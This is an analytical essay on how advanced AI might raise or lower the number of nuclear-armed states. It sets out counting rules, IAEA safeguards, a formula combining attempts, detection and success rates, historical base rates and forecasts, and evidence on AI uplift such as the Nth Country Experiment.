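# The net effect of advanced AI on the number of nuclear-armed states

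## What to count, and the sum to be worked out

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a yearly survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists nine nuclear-armed states: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The number has been nine since North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006.

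Advanced AI (the strongest general-purpose systems of 2026 and more capable successors, up to systems that do most research work) could raise or lower the number of nuclear-armed states. Inspectors and intelligence services could use it to find secret weapons programmes sooner. Governments that want a bomb could use it to work faster or hide better, and a state might decide it needs a bomb because it fears AI-empowered rivals. To net these effects, an estimator has to express them in one unit, and the natural unit is the number of states that hold nuclear weapons.

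### The ten states that built nuclear weapons

| State | First weapon | What the year marks | Armed in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | First test | Yes |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | 1949 | First test | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | First test | Yes |
| France | 1960 | First test | Yes |
| China | 1964 | First test | Yes |
| Israel | 1967 | First weapon, built in secret | Yes, never confirmed |
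| India | 1974 | First test, which India called peaceful | Yes |
| South Africa | About 1979 | First device, built in secret | No |
| Pakistan | 1998 | First tests | Yes |
| North Korea | 2006 | First test | Yes |

Some of these years are uncertain. Israel has never acknowledged its arsenal, and the date of 1967 comes from Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. Pakistan was probably able to assemble a weapon about ten years before it tested one.

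South Africa is the only state that built its own nuclear weapons and then gave them up. Bunk dates the end of the country's six warheads to 1989, when President F. W. de Klerk took office and decided to close the programme. He first told the public about them in 1993.

Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine never built nuclear weapons. Soviet weapons remained in their territory when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and the three governments gave them up in exchange for economic and security assistance. The main reason for leaving the three off a list of former nuclear-armed states is that Moscow kept the launch codes throughout.

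Writers easily confuse the states that have ever built nuclear weapons with those that hold them now. Chaudhry and Klein (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a policy brief for the Future of Life Institute, write that eight states besides the United States have acquired nuclear weapons since 1945. Their list matches today's holders but omits South Africa, so the correct number is nine. The error is small, but calculating how many states acquire nuclear weapons per decade requires data on all ten, including the United States.

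### How a state makes one

No nuclear weapon works without fissile material, which means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Each has its own production route.

Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and a uranium weapon depends on the uranium-235. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Today this is mostly done with centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate out the slightly lighter uranium-235. The safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants around the world, defines highly enriched uranium as 20 per cent or more uranium-235. Most power reactors run on fuel of 3 to 5 per cent, and weapon material is usually around 90 per cent. Much of the trouble in this field arises because the same kind of plant can make both reactor fuel and weapon material.

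Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. In a running reactor, some of the uranium-238 captures neutrons and, after two radioactive decays, becomes plutonium-239. The operator must then separate the plutonium chemically from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. Some countries also reprocess for civilian purposes, to recycle the plutonium as reactor fuel.

Weaponisation is the work left once a state has the fissile material: making metal parts, building the non-nuclear components and joining them into a working device. Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that inspectors concentrate on the material rather than the bomb workshop because enrichment and reprocessing need large plants or give off traces that instruments can detect, whereas weaponisation can be done in small laboratories scattered around a country.

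To plan inspections, the IAEA measures how much missing material would be serious using the "significant quantity", the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 8 kg of plutonium. These figures allow for processing losses and are not critical masses (the amounts that sustain a chain reaction). An advisory group proposed them in 1977 as provisional guidelines, and the agency accepted them as such, not as requirements, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

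Before June 2025, Iran, for example, held roughly 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to the IAEA calculation reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That stockpile contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities.

The IAEA also has planning figures for how long a state would need to turn diverted material into finished metal components: 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three months for material still inside spent fuel, and three to twelve months for uranium enriched below 20 per cent. These figures assume that the state has every plant ready, has tested its processes and has already built the non-nuclear parts, which few beginners would have done. They still show why "timely detection", which means finding an attempt early enough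 for others to act before the first weapon exists, is much harder than finding it at all.

### The treaty and the inspectors

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them, and they accept inspection. In return they keep the right to nuclear energy, and all parties undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty exempts the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China from the ban because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and it calls them "nuclear-weapon States". Because the cut-off date is fixed, there can never be more than five, so this legal category cannot be used to count the states that have the bomb. It leaves out India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced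 its withdrawal in 2003.

The IAEA uses safeguards (accounting, cameras, seals, samples and inspections) to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. What inspectors may examine depends on what a state has signed. Non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT accept comprehensive agreements, which cover all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. India, Israel and Pakistan accept safeguards only on particular items, and the five nuclear-weapon states volunteer some civilian plants for inspection, as reported in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

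Until the 1990s, inspectors spent most of their effort on declared facilities, meaning those a state had reported to them. Iraq ran an extensive secret programme that, as Allison and Herzog recount, the safeguards system largely missed until 1991. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplement to a state's safeguards agreement, and its board approved the model text in 1997. A state that adopts the protocol reports much more, including its uranium mines, and gives inspectors wider access, which helps them look for undeclared facilities. Adoption is voluntary, but a state must have both agreements in force before the IAEA will consider drawing the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful activities.

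Iran shows how little inspectors may see of a state that is still in the treaty. Since the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, they have not been able to return to any of the bombed sites, and in September 2026 the only site they entered was the Bushehr power plant. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. In November, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency was also worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but never opened to inspection. Although the plant is declared, inspectors know about as little of what happens inside it as they would if it were secret.

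On 12 November 2026, Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader, asked the authorities to study leaving the NPT. Iran remained a member and still officially denied seeking a nuclear weapon, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026).

### States, thresholds, warheads and wars

Someone who claims that AI will "make proliferation worse" may have any of several quantities in mind, and they don't move together.

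The quantity to estimate is the number of nuclear-armed states, meaning states that have at least one working nuclear weapon under their own control, whether or not they admit it.

A threshold state has no nuclear weapon, but it has the material, plants and skills to build one quickly. Iran before June 2025 is the usual example. A wider group has much of the skill but not the stockpile. Allison and Herzog estimate that roughly ten technologically advanced NPT members have complete knowledge of the fuel cycle and have not built weapons. Some governments stop near the threshold on purpose, a strategy that political scientists call hedging. AI could reduce the time many countries would need to build a weapon, and so add threshold states without adding nuclear-armed ones. An attempt begins only when a government decides to build a weapon and starts work on it.

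The number of warheads can change without changing the number of nuclear-armed states, as it has recently. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, almost 86 per cent of them Russian or American. The total is falling because those two countries are still dismantling retired warheads, but military stockpiles, which exclude them, grew by about 130 in a year. China's stockpile grew from about 600 to about 620.

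Estimating the number of nuclear-armed states is different from estimating the risk of nuclear war, which is the subject of most writing about AI and nuclear weapons. Chaudhry and Klein worry about AI in nuclear command systems, surveillance good enough to find mobile missiles, and faked evidence in a crisis. All of these dangers could grow among the existing nine nuclear-armed states. Political scientists also disagree about whether a tenth would make war more likely. Kenneth Waltz argued that a slow spread of nuclear weapons would make states more cautious, while Scott Sagan expected accidents and organisational failures to outweigh any such gain.

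### Hard cases for the definition

Israel is the easiest of the awkward cases. It has neither confirmed nor denied having nuclear weapons, but it counts as a nuclear-armed state because specialists agree that the weapons exist and the definition does not require an admission. Including Israel means that the total rests partly on expert judgement rather than public declarations.

A state that has made every part of a weapon but never assembled one is harder to classify. Read strictly, the definition makes it a threshold state, since it holds no working weapon. But assembly might take only days, and outsiders would have little chance of noticing it. An estimator could reasonably count a state as nuclear-armed once it has every part, which would date some arrivals earlier (Pakistan's by about a decade). Either rule works for estimating the effect of AI if the estimator applies the same one to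 the worlds with and without advanced AI. Storing warheads away from missiles, as China does with most of its own, does not change whether a state counts, because the definition does not cover delivery.

States that host another state's nuclear weapons do not count as nuclear-armed. Russia has been preparing sites for nuclear weapons in Belarus, and under NATO's sharing arrangements American bombs are stored at bases in several European countries whose pilots train to drop them. Russia and the United States keep control of these weapons, and Article I of the NPT prohibits the nuclear-weapon States from transferring that control to anyone. If a host gained the power to use the weapons on its own authority, it would become a nuclear-armed state without having enriched any uranium. That route is so different from a weapons programme that the sum below leaves it out.

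### The known count and the true count

Suppose a tenth state has hidden a few nuclear weapons for five years, and next year analysts use a new AI tool to find them in satellite images and trade records. Published lists would go from nine nuclear-armed states to ten, although the true number was already ten. Anyone who compared the lists before and after would wrongly conclude that AI had added a nuclear-armed state, when it had only helped correct the count. Conversely, if AI helped a state arm in secret, the lists would stay at nine while the true number rose.

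This has happened before, without AI. South Africa had nuclear weapons for about a decade, and its government confirmed this only after dismantling them.

Counts of attempts have the same problem. Allison and Herzog check their assumed rate of secret attempts against the number of clandestine programmes that have come to light since 1991. That number leaves out programmes nobody found, and better detection would raise it even if no more governments were trying. The sum that follows uses true numbers, including anything undetected. Nobody can observe these directly, so each has to be estimated from several kinds of evidence.

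### The sum

The expected number of additional nuclear-armed states in a decade, N, is

N = A × [(1 − d) × s_u + d × s_d] − G

| Symbol | Meaning | How advanced AI might change it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Attempts that begin in the decade | Up if the work looks easier or rivals look more frightening; down if governments expect discovery |
| d | Chance that others detect an attempt in time | Up with better monitoring; down with better hiding or a faster programme |
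| s_u | Chance that an attempt not detected in time produces a weapon | Up with technical help |
| s_d | Chance that an attempt detected in time still produces a weapon | Up if the programme moves faster than the response; down if clear evidence unites other governments |
| G | Nuclear-armed states that disarm in the decade | Down if they come to fear AI-empowered rivals |

The term in square brackets is the average chance that an attempt succeeds. A share d of attempts is discovered in time and succeeds with chance s_d, and the remaining share, 1 − d, succeeds with chance s_u. Multiplying this average by the number of attempts gives the number of states that become nuclear-armed, and subtracting G, the number that stop being nuclear-armed, gives the net change. An attempt that spans two decades counts once, in the decade in which the government made its decision.

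"Undetected" in s_u means undetected in time, so a programme that intelligence services discover a month after it has finished its first weapon counts as undetected. s_u is less than one because secret programmes also fail for lack of skill or money, and some leaders change their minds. s_d is well above zero. Inspectors and foreign governments had serious evidence against North Korea from the early 1990s, but it still tested a weapon in 2006.

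With everything else held fixed, a small rise in d lowers N by A × (s_u − s_d) for each unit of d. If detected programmes succeed as often as undetected ones, that difference is zero and raising d does not lower N. The value of AI to inspectors therefore depends on what governments do with their findings.

Multiplying the number of attempts by their average chance of success gives the expected number of new nuclear-armed states, and this offers a quick check on other people's estimates. If advanced AI made governments a quarter more likely to try, the average chance of success would have to fall by a fifth just to keep the number of new nuclear-armed states level (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). An analyst who studies only detection, or only motives, is missing one of the two factors.

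Holding everything else fixed is a simplification, because the terms interact. The most important link is from d to A, since a government that expects discovery has less reason to start. The IAEA lists deterrence among the objectives of safeguards and expects it to grow with the agency's ability to detect, but concedes that the effect is "essentially non-quantifiable". Better detection would then lower N in two ways, by stopping some programmes and by preventing others from starting. Part of that reduction may be lost, since the governments that still try are probably more determined and more likely to succeed than those that were deterred. Speed also affects several terms. A shorter programme raises s_u, and it lowers d because a discovery that would once have come in time now comes too late.

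Allison and Herzog's model gives an idea of how much the link between detection and attempts could matter. The rate of secret attempts starts at 0.05 a year and can rise towards 0.20 once technology clearly favours those who hide. In the scenario with the fastest AI progress and only ordinary improvements in detection, the model yields 0.40 undetected attempts in ten years if the rate stays constant and 1.44 if it can rise. Allison and Herzog had no precedent for the settings behind this increase and chose them for plausibility, so its size is only illustrative.

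Their 1.44 is also easy to misread because they introduce it as a probability, which cannot exceed one. Their table of parameters correctly defines it as the expected number of undetected attempts, which corresponds to A × (1 − d) in the notation above. To get the number of new nuclear-armed states, one would multiply it by s_u and then add the programmes that succeed despite detection.

N is an average over many ways the decade might go, so it can be a fraction. If arrivals were independent and nobody disarmed, an N of 0.4 would mean about a one-in-three chance of at least one new nuclear-armed state (1 − e^−0.4 ≈ 0.33). Real arrivals aren't independent, since one state's bomb can frighten its neighbours into wanting their own, so several arrivals in one decade are more likely than independence would imply.

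AI's net effect is the difference between two versions of this sum for the same decade:

Net effect = N (with advanced AI) − N (without advanced AI)

A positive result means that advanced AI adds nuclear-armed states. The comparison is with a world without advanced AI, where programmes and inspectors still have their own staff, the published literature and ordinary software, and the politics of the decade are the same except where AI would have changed them. Comparing the 2030s with the 2010s would not isolate AI's effect, because other things changed between the two decades. If Iran built a weapon in 2029, the strikes of 2025, the war that began in February 2026 and the argument in Tehran over the NPT would explain much of it, and all of these belong in both worlds. Only the change that AI made to Iran's chances of building a weapon would count as AI's effect.

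## Estimating how many states would arm without advanced AI

We can't observe the 2030s without advanced AI, so we have to estimate N for that world from the past. Over eighty years, somewhere between sixteen and twenty-five states have tried to acquire nuclear weapons, and ten have succeeded. There are also many old forecasts whose outcomes are now known.

### How many states have tried

Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) dates the start and any end of each known national effort. It finds that 31 countries had at least explored a weapons programme, 17 had launched one and ten had acquired deliverable weapons. The figure of 17 is the least certain, since a copy of the paper's summary posted on another website eleven days later gives 16. Readers can redo the count with Our World in Data (2024), which extends Bleek's coding to 2023.

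Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for “Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation”*, list 21 states with programmes. For the five recognised nuclear powers, they date each programme from the year the country's leader authorised the work. That date is seldom available for secret programmes, so they generally use the year in which suspicious nuclear activity visibly increased. They leave out Australia, which took part in a British project, and Egypt, which never obtained the large reactors it needed. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on American intelligence, counts 25 states thought to have made an attempt. The historical success rate depends heavily on how an attempt is defined, since ten successes are 63 per cent of 16 attempts but 40 per cent of 25.

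Jo and Gartzke's dates allow the programmes to be sorted by the decade they began. Each state appears once, under the decade of its first programme.

| Decade | States that began a programme | How many of them ever got a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| 1940s | United States, Soviet Union, United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, Sweden, Yugoslavia | 3 |
| 1950s | France, Israel, China | 3 |
| 1960s | India, Taiwan | 1 |
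| 1970s | South Africa, South Korea, Pakistan, Iraq, Iran, Argentina, Brazil | 2 |
| 1980s | Romania, North Korea | 1 |
| 1990s | None | – |

Six of the ten states that began pursuing nuclear weapons before 1960 acquired them. Of the eleven that began later, four acquired them, and Iran's outcome is still undecided. The number of states beginning the pursuit also fell, from seven in the 1970s to two in the 1980s and none in the 1990s.

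The list counts India, Yugoslavia and Iran once each, although all three stopped and started again. Counting each restart as a new attempt would raise the total from 21 to 24. The list also omits Libya, which another list that Jo and Gartzke cite describes as "still trying", and Syria, whose secret reactor Israel bombed in 2007, after Jo and Gartzke had finished their list. These gaps matter most for recent decades, where one or two extra attempts would change the rate a great deal.

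### The rate, and whether it has fallen

The ten states that built nuclear weapons all did so between 1945 and 2006. Ten arrivals in 62 years is 0.16 a year.

The rate at which states arm has probably fallen, since no state is known to have armed in the twenty years from 2007 to 2026. If the old rate of 0.16 states a year still held and states armed independently of one another, the chance of twenty years without a new nuclear-armed state would be e^(−0.16 × 20), or about 4 per cent.

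That 4 per cent makes the evidence for a slowdown look a little stronger than it is. The calculation ends the first period in 2006, the year a state armed, which makes the old rate higher than it would be with an end date chosen without regard to when states armed. Over the whole span from 1945 to 2026 the rate is 0.12 a year, and at that rate the chance of twenty years with no new nuclear-armed state is about 9 per cent. There has also been a gap almost as long before. By the dates in the table of ten states, nobody armed between South Africa in 1979 and Pakistan in 1998, so an observer who concluded in 1997 that proliferation had ended would have been wrong within a year.

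Dividing zero new nuclear-armed states by the twenty years of the quiet period gives a rate of zero, which would wrongly imply that another is impossible. A standard remedy is to add half an event, which gives 0.5/20, or 0.025 new states a year. Over a decade, that means 0.25 new states and about a 22 per cent chance of at least one. (A fuller Bayesian calculation, which also allows for uncertainty about the rate itself, gives about 18 per cent.) The estimate is imprecise, because even if the true rate were four times as high, at 0.1 a year, there would still be about a one-in-seven chance of twenty years with no new states.

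| Period | New nuclear-armed states | Expected in a decade at that rate | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–2006 | 10 | 1.6 | 80% |
| 1945–2026 | 10 | 1.2 | 70% |
| 1970–2026 (since the NPT took effect) | 4 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 1991–2026 (since the Cold War) | 2 | 0.56 | 43% |
| 2007–2026 | 0 | 0.25 | 22% |

The row for the years since the Cold War includes Pakistan if its weapon is dated to its 1998 tests. Jo and Gartzke date it to 1987, when the head of Pakistan's enrichment work hinted that the country had one. With their date, only North Korea remains in the row, and the expected number of states that arm drops from 0.56 to 0.28.

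Which period to use as the baseline depends on why the rate fell. Jeff Kaplow, a political scientist, points out that most statistical work treats the causes of proliferation as constant since 1945, although nuclear technology has become easier to get, the strategic environment has shifted, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and its inspections have been introduced. Easier access to the technology should have raised the rate, so something else must have more than offset it. The treaty is the obvious candidate, but studies of its effect have reached different results, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. The effect is hard to measure partly because governments that don't want a bomb sign more readily than those that do, so members would arm less often even if the treaty did nothing. This uncertainty matters for the baseline because,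 if the treaty and American alliances lowered the rate, it could rise again when they weaken.

States have given up nuclear weapons less often than they have acquired them. The ten states have held nuclear weapons for about 540 state-years in total, and only one of them, South Africa, has given them up. At that rate, G for today's nine would be about 0.17 a decade. This is probably too high, since none of the nine is close to disarming. The baselines below set G at zero, and G matters to the net effect only if AI changes it.

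### What became of earlier forecasts

President John F. Kennedy made the best-known forecast of nuclear proliferation at a press conference in March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons. He said he feared that there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975 unless efforts to stop the spread succeeded. There were six in 1970 and seven in 1975. His warning helped motivate the diplomacy that led to the NPT, which may partly explain why fewer states armed than he feared. Even so, anyone who planned for fifteen nuclear-armed states by 1975 would have planned for about twice the actual number.

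Kennedy's intelligence agencies had already begun to do better. Miller (2021) examined nearly 200 American assessments of foreign governments' nuclear intentions, made between 1957 and 1966, and found that almost 80 per cent were correct. He counted an assessment as correct if it gave more than even odds to something that happened within the stated time, or less than even odds to something that did not. His default period was ten years, the same as in the sum for N.

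Most of the false alarms came early. Miller's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* reports that only 43.8 per cent of predictions that a state would proliferate were right in 1957 and 1958, compared with 84.3 per cent from 1960 to 1966. The early analysts were also badly overconfident. Outcomes they treated as certain happened 43 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent in the later period.

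Percentages like these can overstate a forecaster's skill, since predicting "no bomb" for most countries is easy. A fairer test compares the forecasts with a baseline that assigns every country the average frequency. The appendix does this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened. Lower is better, and a constant guess of 50 per cent scores 0.25. For countries that American intelligence had singled out as targets, the early estimates scored 0.520, much worse than the baseline's 0.243. The later ones scored 0.065, against a baseline of 0.230. So skill beyond the base rate is possible, at least for an agency with secret sources and a few years of mistakes to learn from.

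Seven countries account for much of the early error. In the 1950s, the estimates wrongly attributed nuclear intentions at least twice to Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany, but they judged these countries much more accurately in the 1960s. All were industrial countries, and most were American allies. Sweden's case shows that the scoring also involves judgement, because Jo and Gartzke count it as having had a programme throughout those years. When Miller used Bleek's list of programmes instead of the original one, overall accuracy fell to 75.3 per cent, but the improvement between the two periods remained.

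Other researchers who graded American intelligence disagree about which way it errs. *Misunderestimation* covers sixteen states and concludes that the United States overestimated programmes much more often than it underestimated them or got them right. Koch, in *Weapons grade*, reports similar research by the political scientist Alexander Montgomery-Amo, who found overestimates in nine of sixteen cases and blamed policy for distorting many of them. One of his examples was the American claim that North Korea had a developed centrifuge programme, which he doubted. In November 2010, however, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a centrifuge plant.

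Alex Bollfrass, writing for the political science site Good Authority, gives almost the opposite account. By his calculation, American and British estimates were right well over 90 per cent of the time, and since the 1960s underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates. Some of the gap probably arises because Montgomery-Amo gives a verdict on each country, while Bollfrass scores individual estimates, so a long run of correct, uneventful reports on one country raises his percentage. The two also draw on different countries and documents.

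A narrower comparison is more useful for forecasting the next decade. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* examines assessments of India and Argentina by American, British and West German agencies from the 1960s to the 1980s, and finds that the agencies habitually exaggerated only when they expected an arms race. Extra caution is therefore needed with predictions that one state's bomb will lead its neighbour to build one, which make up a large part of the current worry about proliferation.

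The same study shows how much a forecast's wording can matter. In 1969 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India tested a device five years and four months later. The forecast was literally correct, but it was of little use to a minister who had assumed India would not be a problem for another decade.

### Why statistical models don't settle it

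Looking at the traits of individual countries might give a better estimate than a historical average. *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (Singh and Way, 2004) divides the path to a weapon into three stages and tests which factors move states along it. It finds strong links between proliferation and economic development, external threats, the lack of a great power's security guarantee and weak integration into the world economy. All of these seem sensible, and later studies added many more.

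In 2016 the political scientist Mark Bell put 31 such variables through three tests. The first reran the analysis with many different combinations of variables to see which results survived. The second fitted models to some of the cases and used them to predict the rest. The third used random forests, a machine-learning method that splits the data repeatedly to find complicated patterns. Few of the variables explained much, and even fewer helped with prediction. According to *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies* (Solingen and Malnight 2023), the models offered little predictive power beyond that of an extremely simple one.

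Solingen and Malnight accept the finding but attribute it more to flawed measurements than to the ideas behind them. Trade as a share of the economy, for example, is a poor guide to whether a government wants to join the world economy. South Korea traded very little in 1964, when President Park chose an export-led course. Solingen and Malnight think the politics of ruling coalitions is a better predictor, since governments that gave up nuclear ambitions after 1970 generally did so while opening their economies. That may be right, but Bell's 31 variables did not include coalition politics, so his results don't show whether it predicts better than the variables that failed his test.

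Only ten states have built nuclear weapons in eighty years, which may be too little data for any model to learn from. A reasonable estimate therefore starts from the historical rate and adjusts it only modestly for the features of particular countries.

### The pressures of 2026

Apart from Iran, the strongest reason to expect states to arm at a higher rate than in the quiet twenty years is doubt about extended deterrence, a nuclear-armed state's promise to defend an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary. If allies stop believing the American promise, some of the world's most technically capable states lose a reason not to arm. This doubt has many causes unrelated to AI, so it belongs in the baseline.

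Jo and Gartzke date South Korea's earlier nuclear weapons programme to 1971, when President Park told a committee to look for ways to make them. The next year his government signed an agreement with France for a reprocessing plant. It ratified the NPT in April 1975, after receiving American guarantees of protection. Polls now regularly find that most South Koreans want their country to have nuclear weapons. Respondents risk nothing by saying so, but a government that acted on their wishes would risk sanctions and the loss of its alliance with the United States. This support makes an attempt easier to defend at home, but by itself it is weak evidence that one is coming.

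West Germany doubted its alliance with the United States in the 1960s but did not build a bomb. American analysts had expected worries about Washington's reliability to make Bonn consider one, and the likely Soviet reaction and domestic opposition to hold it back. Miller judges in an appendix that the analysts were mostly right, and for mostly the right reasons. West Germany preferred a shared arrangement under American leadership to a bomb of its own.

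Several proposals in Europe and Japan would likewise not create a new national arsenal. Poland's president has argued publicly for a Polish part in nuclear deterrence. France has offered European partners "forward deterrence", but it alone would decide whether to use its weapons. An ally that trusts the French promise has less reason to start its own programme. Part of Japan's debate concerns its three non-nuclear principles, which are not to possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. Dropping only the third would allow American weapons into Japan and leave N unchanged. These debates could also make new arsenals more likely, since a country that has openly discussed nuclear weapons for years may find a national programme less shocking.

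The NPT's review conferences are a poor gauge of how many states will arm. The 2015 and 2022 conferences both ended without an agreed final document, and no state is known to have armed as a result. A failed conference may reveal discontent with the treaty, but on its own it justifies only a small increase in the estimate.

### How to read a current forecast

Forecasting platforms and expert surveys can help check a baseline, but their figures need converting first. A 50 per cent chance of at least one new nuclear-armed state in a decade corresponds to an N of about 0.7 if arrivals are independent (−ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69), and to a higher N if they cluster. The share of surveyed experts who expect a given country to have the bomb is not a probability. If every expert put the chance at 55 per cent, that share would be 100 per cent.

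The choice of event in the question matters as much, because possessing, testing and announcing a weapon can happen many years apart. Jo and Gartzke date Pakistan's first weapon to eleven years before its first test. India tested a device in 1974, but they judge that it first had weapons ready for quick assembly in 1988, fourteen years later. Israel has never announced that it has nuclear weapons.

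Another problem with using forecasts made in 2026 as a baseline is that forecasters who expect AI to affect proliferation have already included some of that effect in their numbers. Adding AI's full effect on top would count that part twice. The most direct way to avoid this is to also ask forecasters about the same decade with AI no more capable than it was in, say, 2020. The difference between their two answers would be their estimate of AI's net effect.

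### Three baselines

| Baseline | Attempts in the decade (A) | Average chance of success | New nuclear-armed states | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 22% |
| Central | 1.1 | 0.36 | 0.4 | 33% |
| High | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 63% |

The low and central rows use the success rate of programmes that began after 1959, which is four in eleven. The number of attempts is calculated from that rate and the expected number of new states, so it is no more certain than they are. The central estimate of attempts is about twice Allison and Herzog's starting rate, which comes to 0.5 secret attempts a decade, partly because a government that left the NPT could build a weapon openly.

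The low baseline assumes that the next decade will resemble the last two. It fits the view that allied governments talk about arming mostly to get firmer promises from Washington, and that Iran will stay short of a weapon.

The central baseline of 0.4 is close to the midpoint of the two rates for the years since the Cold War, 0.28 and 0.56. It reflects both the pressures of 2026 and the long record of capable countries that talked about a bomb but did not build one. The 0.4 could come from a 20 per cent chance that Iran arms within the decade, plus another 0.2 divided among South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Japan, Poland and all other countries. Someone who gives Iran alone an even chance, after the attacks on its nuclear plants and the argument in Tehran over the treaty, would need a baseline of at least 0.5.

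The high baseline of 1.0 is above the average since 1970 but below the average for the whole nuclear age. It assumes two attempts in the decade, compared with seven new programmes in the 1970s. The chance of success is higher because some of the attempts would come from rich industrial states, and foreign pressure, the main restraint on such states, may no longer stop them. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under such pressure in the 1970s, and South Korea also had American guarantees. An ally that arms because it no longer trusts the United States has less to lose by defying it. If one such state's bomb prompted another state to build one, new nuclear states would tend to appear in clusters, and the chance of at least one would be somewhat below 63 per cent for the same expected number.

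## Estimating how far AI speeds a weapons programme

Advanced AI could shorten a weapons programme and help a team solve problems that would otherwise have defeated it. How much it helps depends on what has held programmes back. AI would help a great deal if a state mainly lacked knowledge, and less if it lacked fissile material, equipment or competent managers. The quantity to estimate is uplift, the gain from AI over what a programme could do with its own staff, the published literature and ordinary software. In the sum for N, uplift raises s_u, the success rate of undetected attempts, and lowers d, the chance of timely detection.

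### Three physicists and a library

In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two physicists to design a nuclear weapon without using classified information. David Dobson and David Pipkorn had just finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment, the "nth" country being the next to get the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025) published the surviving records, from which government reviewers had cut most of the technical content.

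The team could use open literature and the laboratory's computers. It could communicate with its supervising committee only in writing, because the managers worried that an expert's raised eyebrow might tell the physicists whether they were on the right track. The managers had expected the work to take a year, but it took almost three years part-time, or about three person-years in all. The physicists finished a draft report in December 1966 and put the design through a "hypothetical test" in April 1967, without anything being built.

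Popular accounts overstate how certain it is that the design would have worked. Dobson recalled decades later that James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, told the team its device would have produced an explosion of roughly Hiroshima's size. At the time, however, two Livermore reviewers thought the physicists had too little firm information to be confident of the yield, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). The historian Alex Wellerstein's *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012) quotes their finding that the laboratory's more detailed calculations disagreed with the team's numbers. Much of the critique is still secret, so outsiders can't tell how serious the disagreement was.

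The physicists also made their task harder than necessary by choosing a plutonium weapon over a simpler uranium one, partly because they found the problem more interesting. The reviewers remarked that a government in a hurry might have chosen differently, so three years could overstate the time needed for a first design. But the team was also unusually able. Asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested not, because these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

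The experiment tested only the design. The same report estimated that the plants for making plutonium would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run, and would need a staff of several hundred. Plutonium production was listed as the major expense. A staff of 300 would do three person-years of work, as much as the whole design had taken, in about four days. An AI model that helped only with a paper design would therefore speed up a small part of the work, which able people could already do from a library in the 1960s.

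### Skills that documents don't carry

Most of the argument about AI and proliferation is instead about tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by doing the work and that written instructions do not fully convey. Examples are a machinist's ability to hear that a cut is going wrong and a chemist's knowledge of which step in a published recipe usually fails. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues from the history of weapons programmes and from designers' recollections that such skill is crucial to making the bomb. The paper suggests that if a whole generation of designers retired without training successors, a country that wanted weapons again would partly have to reinvent them.

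The first bomb programme shows how easily theorists can underestimate the practical work. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi write that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the bomb, because the job would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand people, many of them to work on engineering problems that the physicists had not taken seriously.

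Later programmes often started with good information and still took years. Dennis reviews several in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet scientists plans of the American plutonium bomb, but they needed four years to build the industry to make one, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project (the American wartime programme) had taken. Livermore, founded in 1952 with full access to Los Alamos's written knowledge, failed in its first two nuclear tests, and one explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing.

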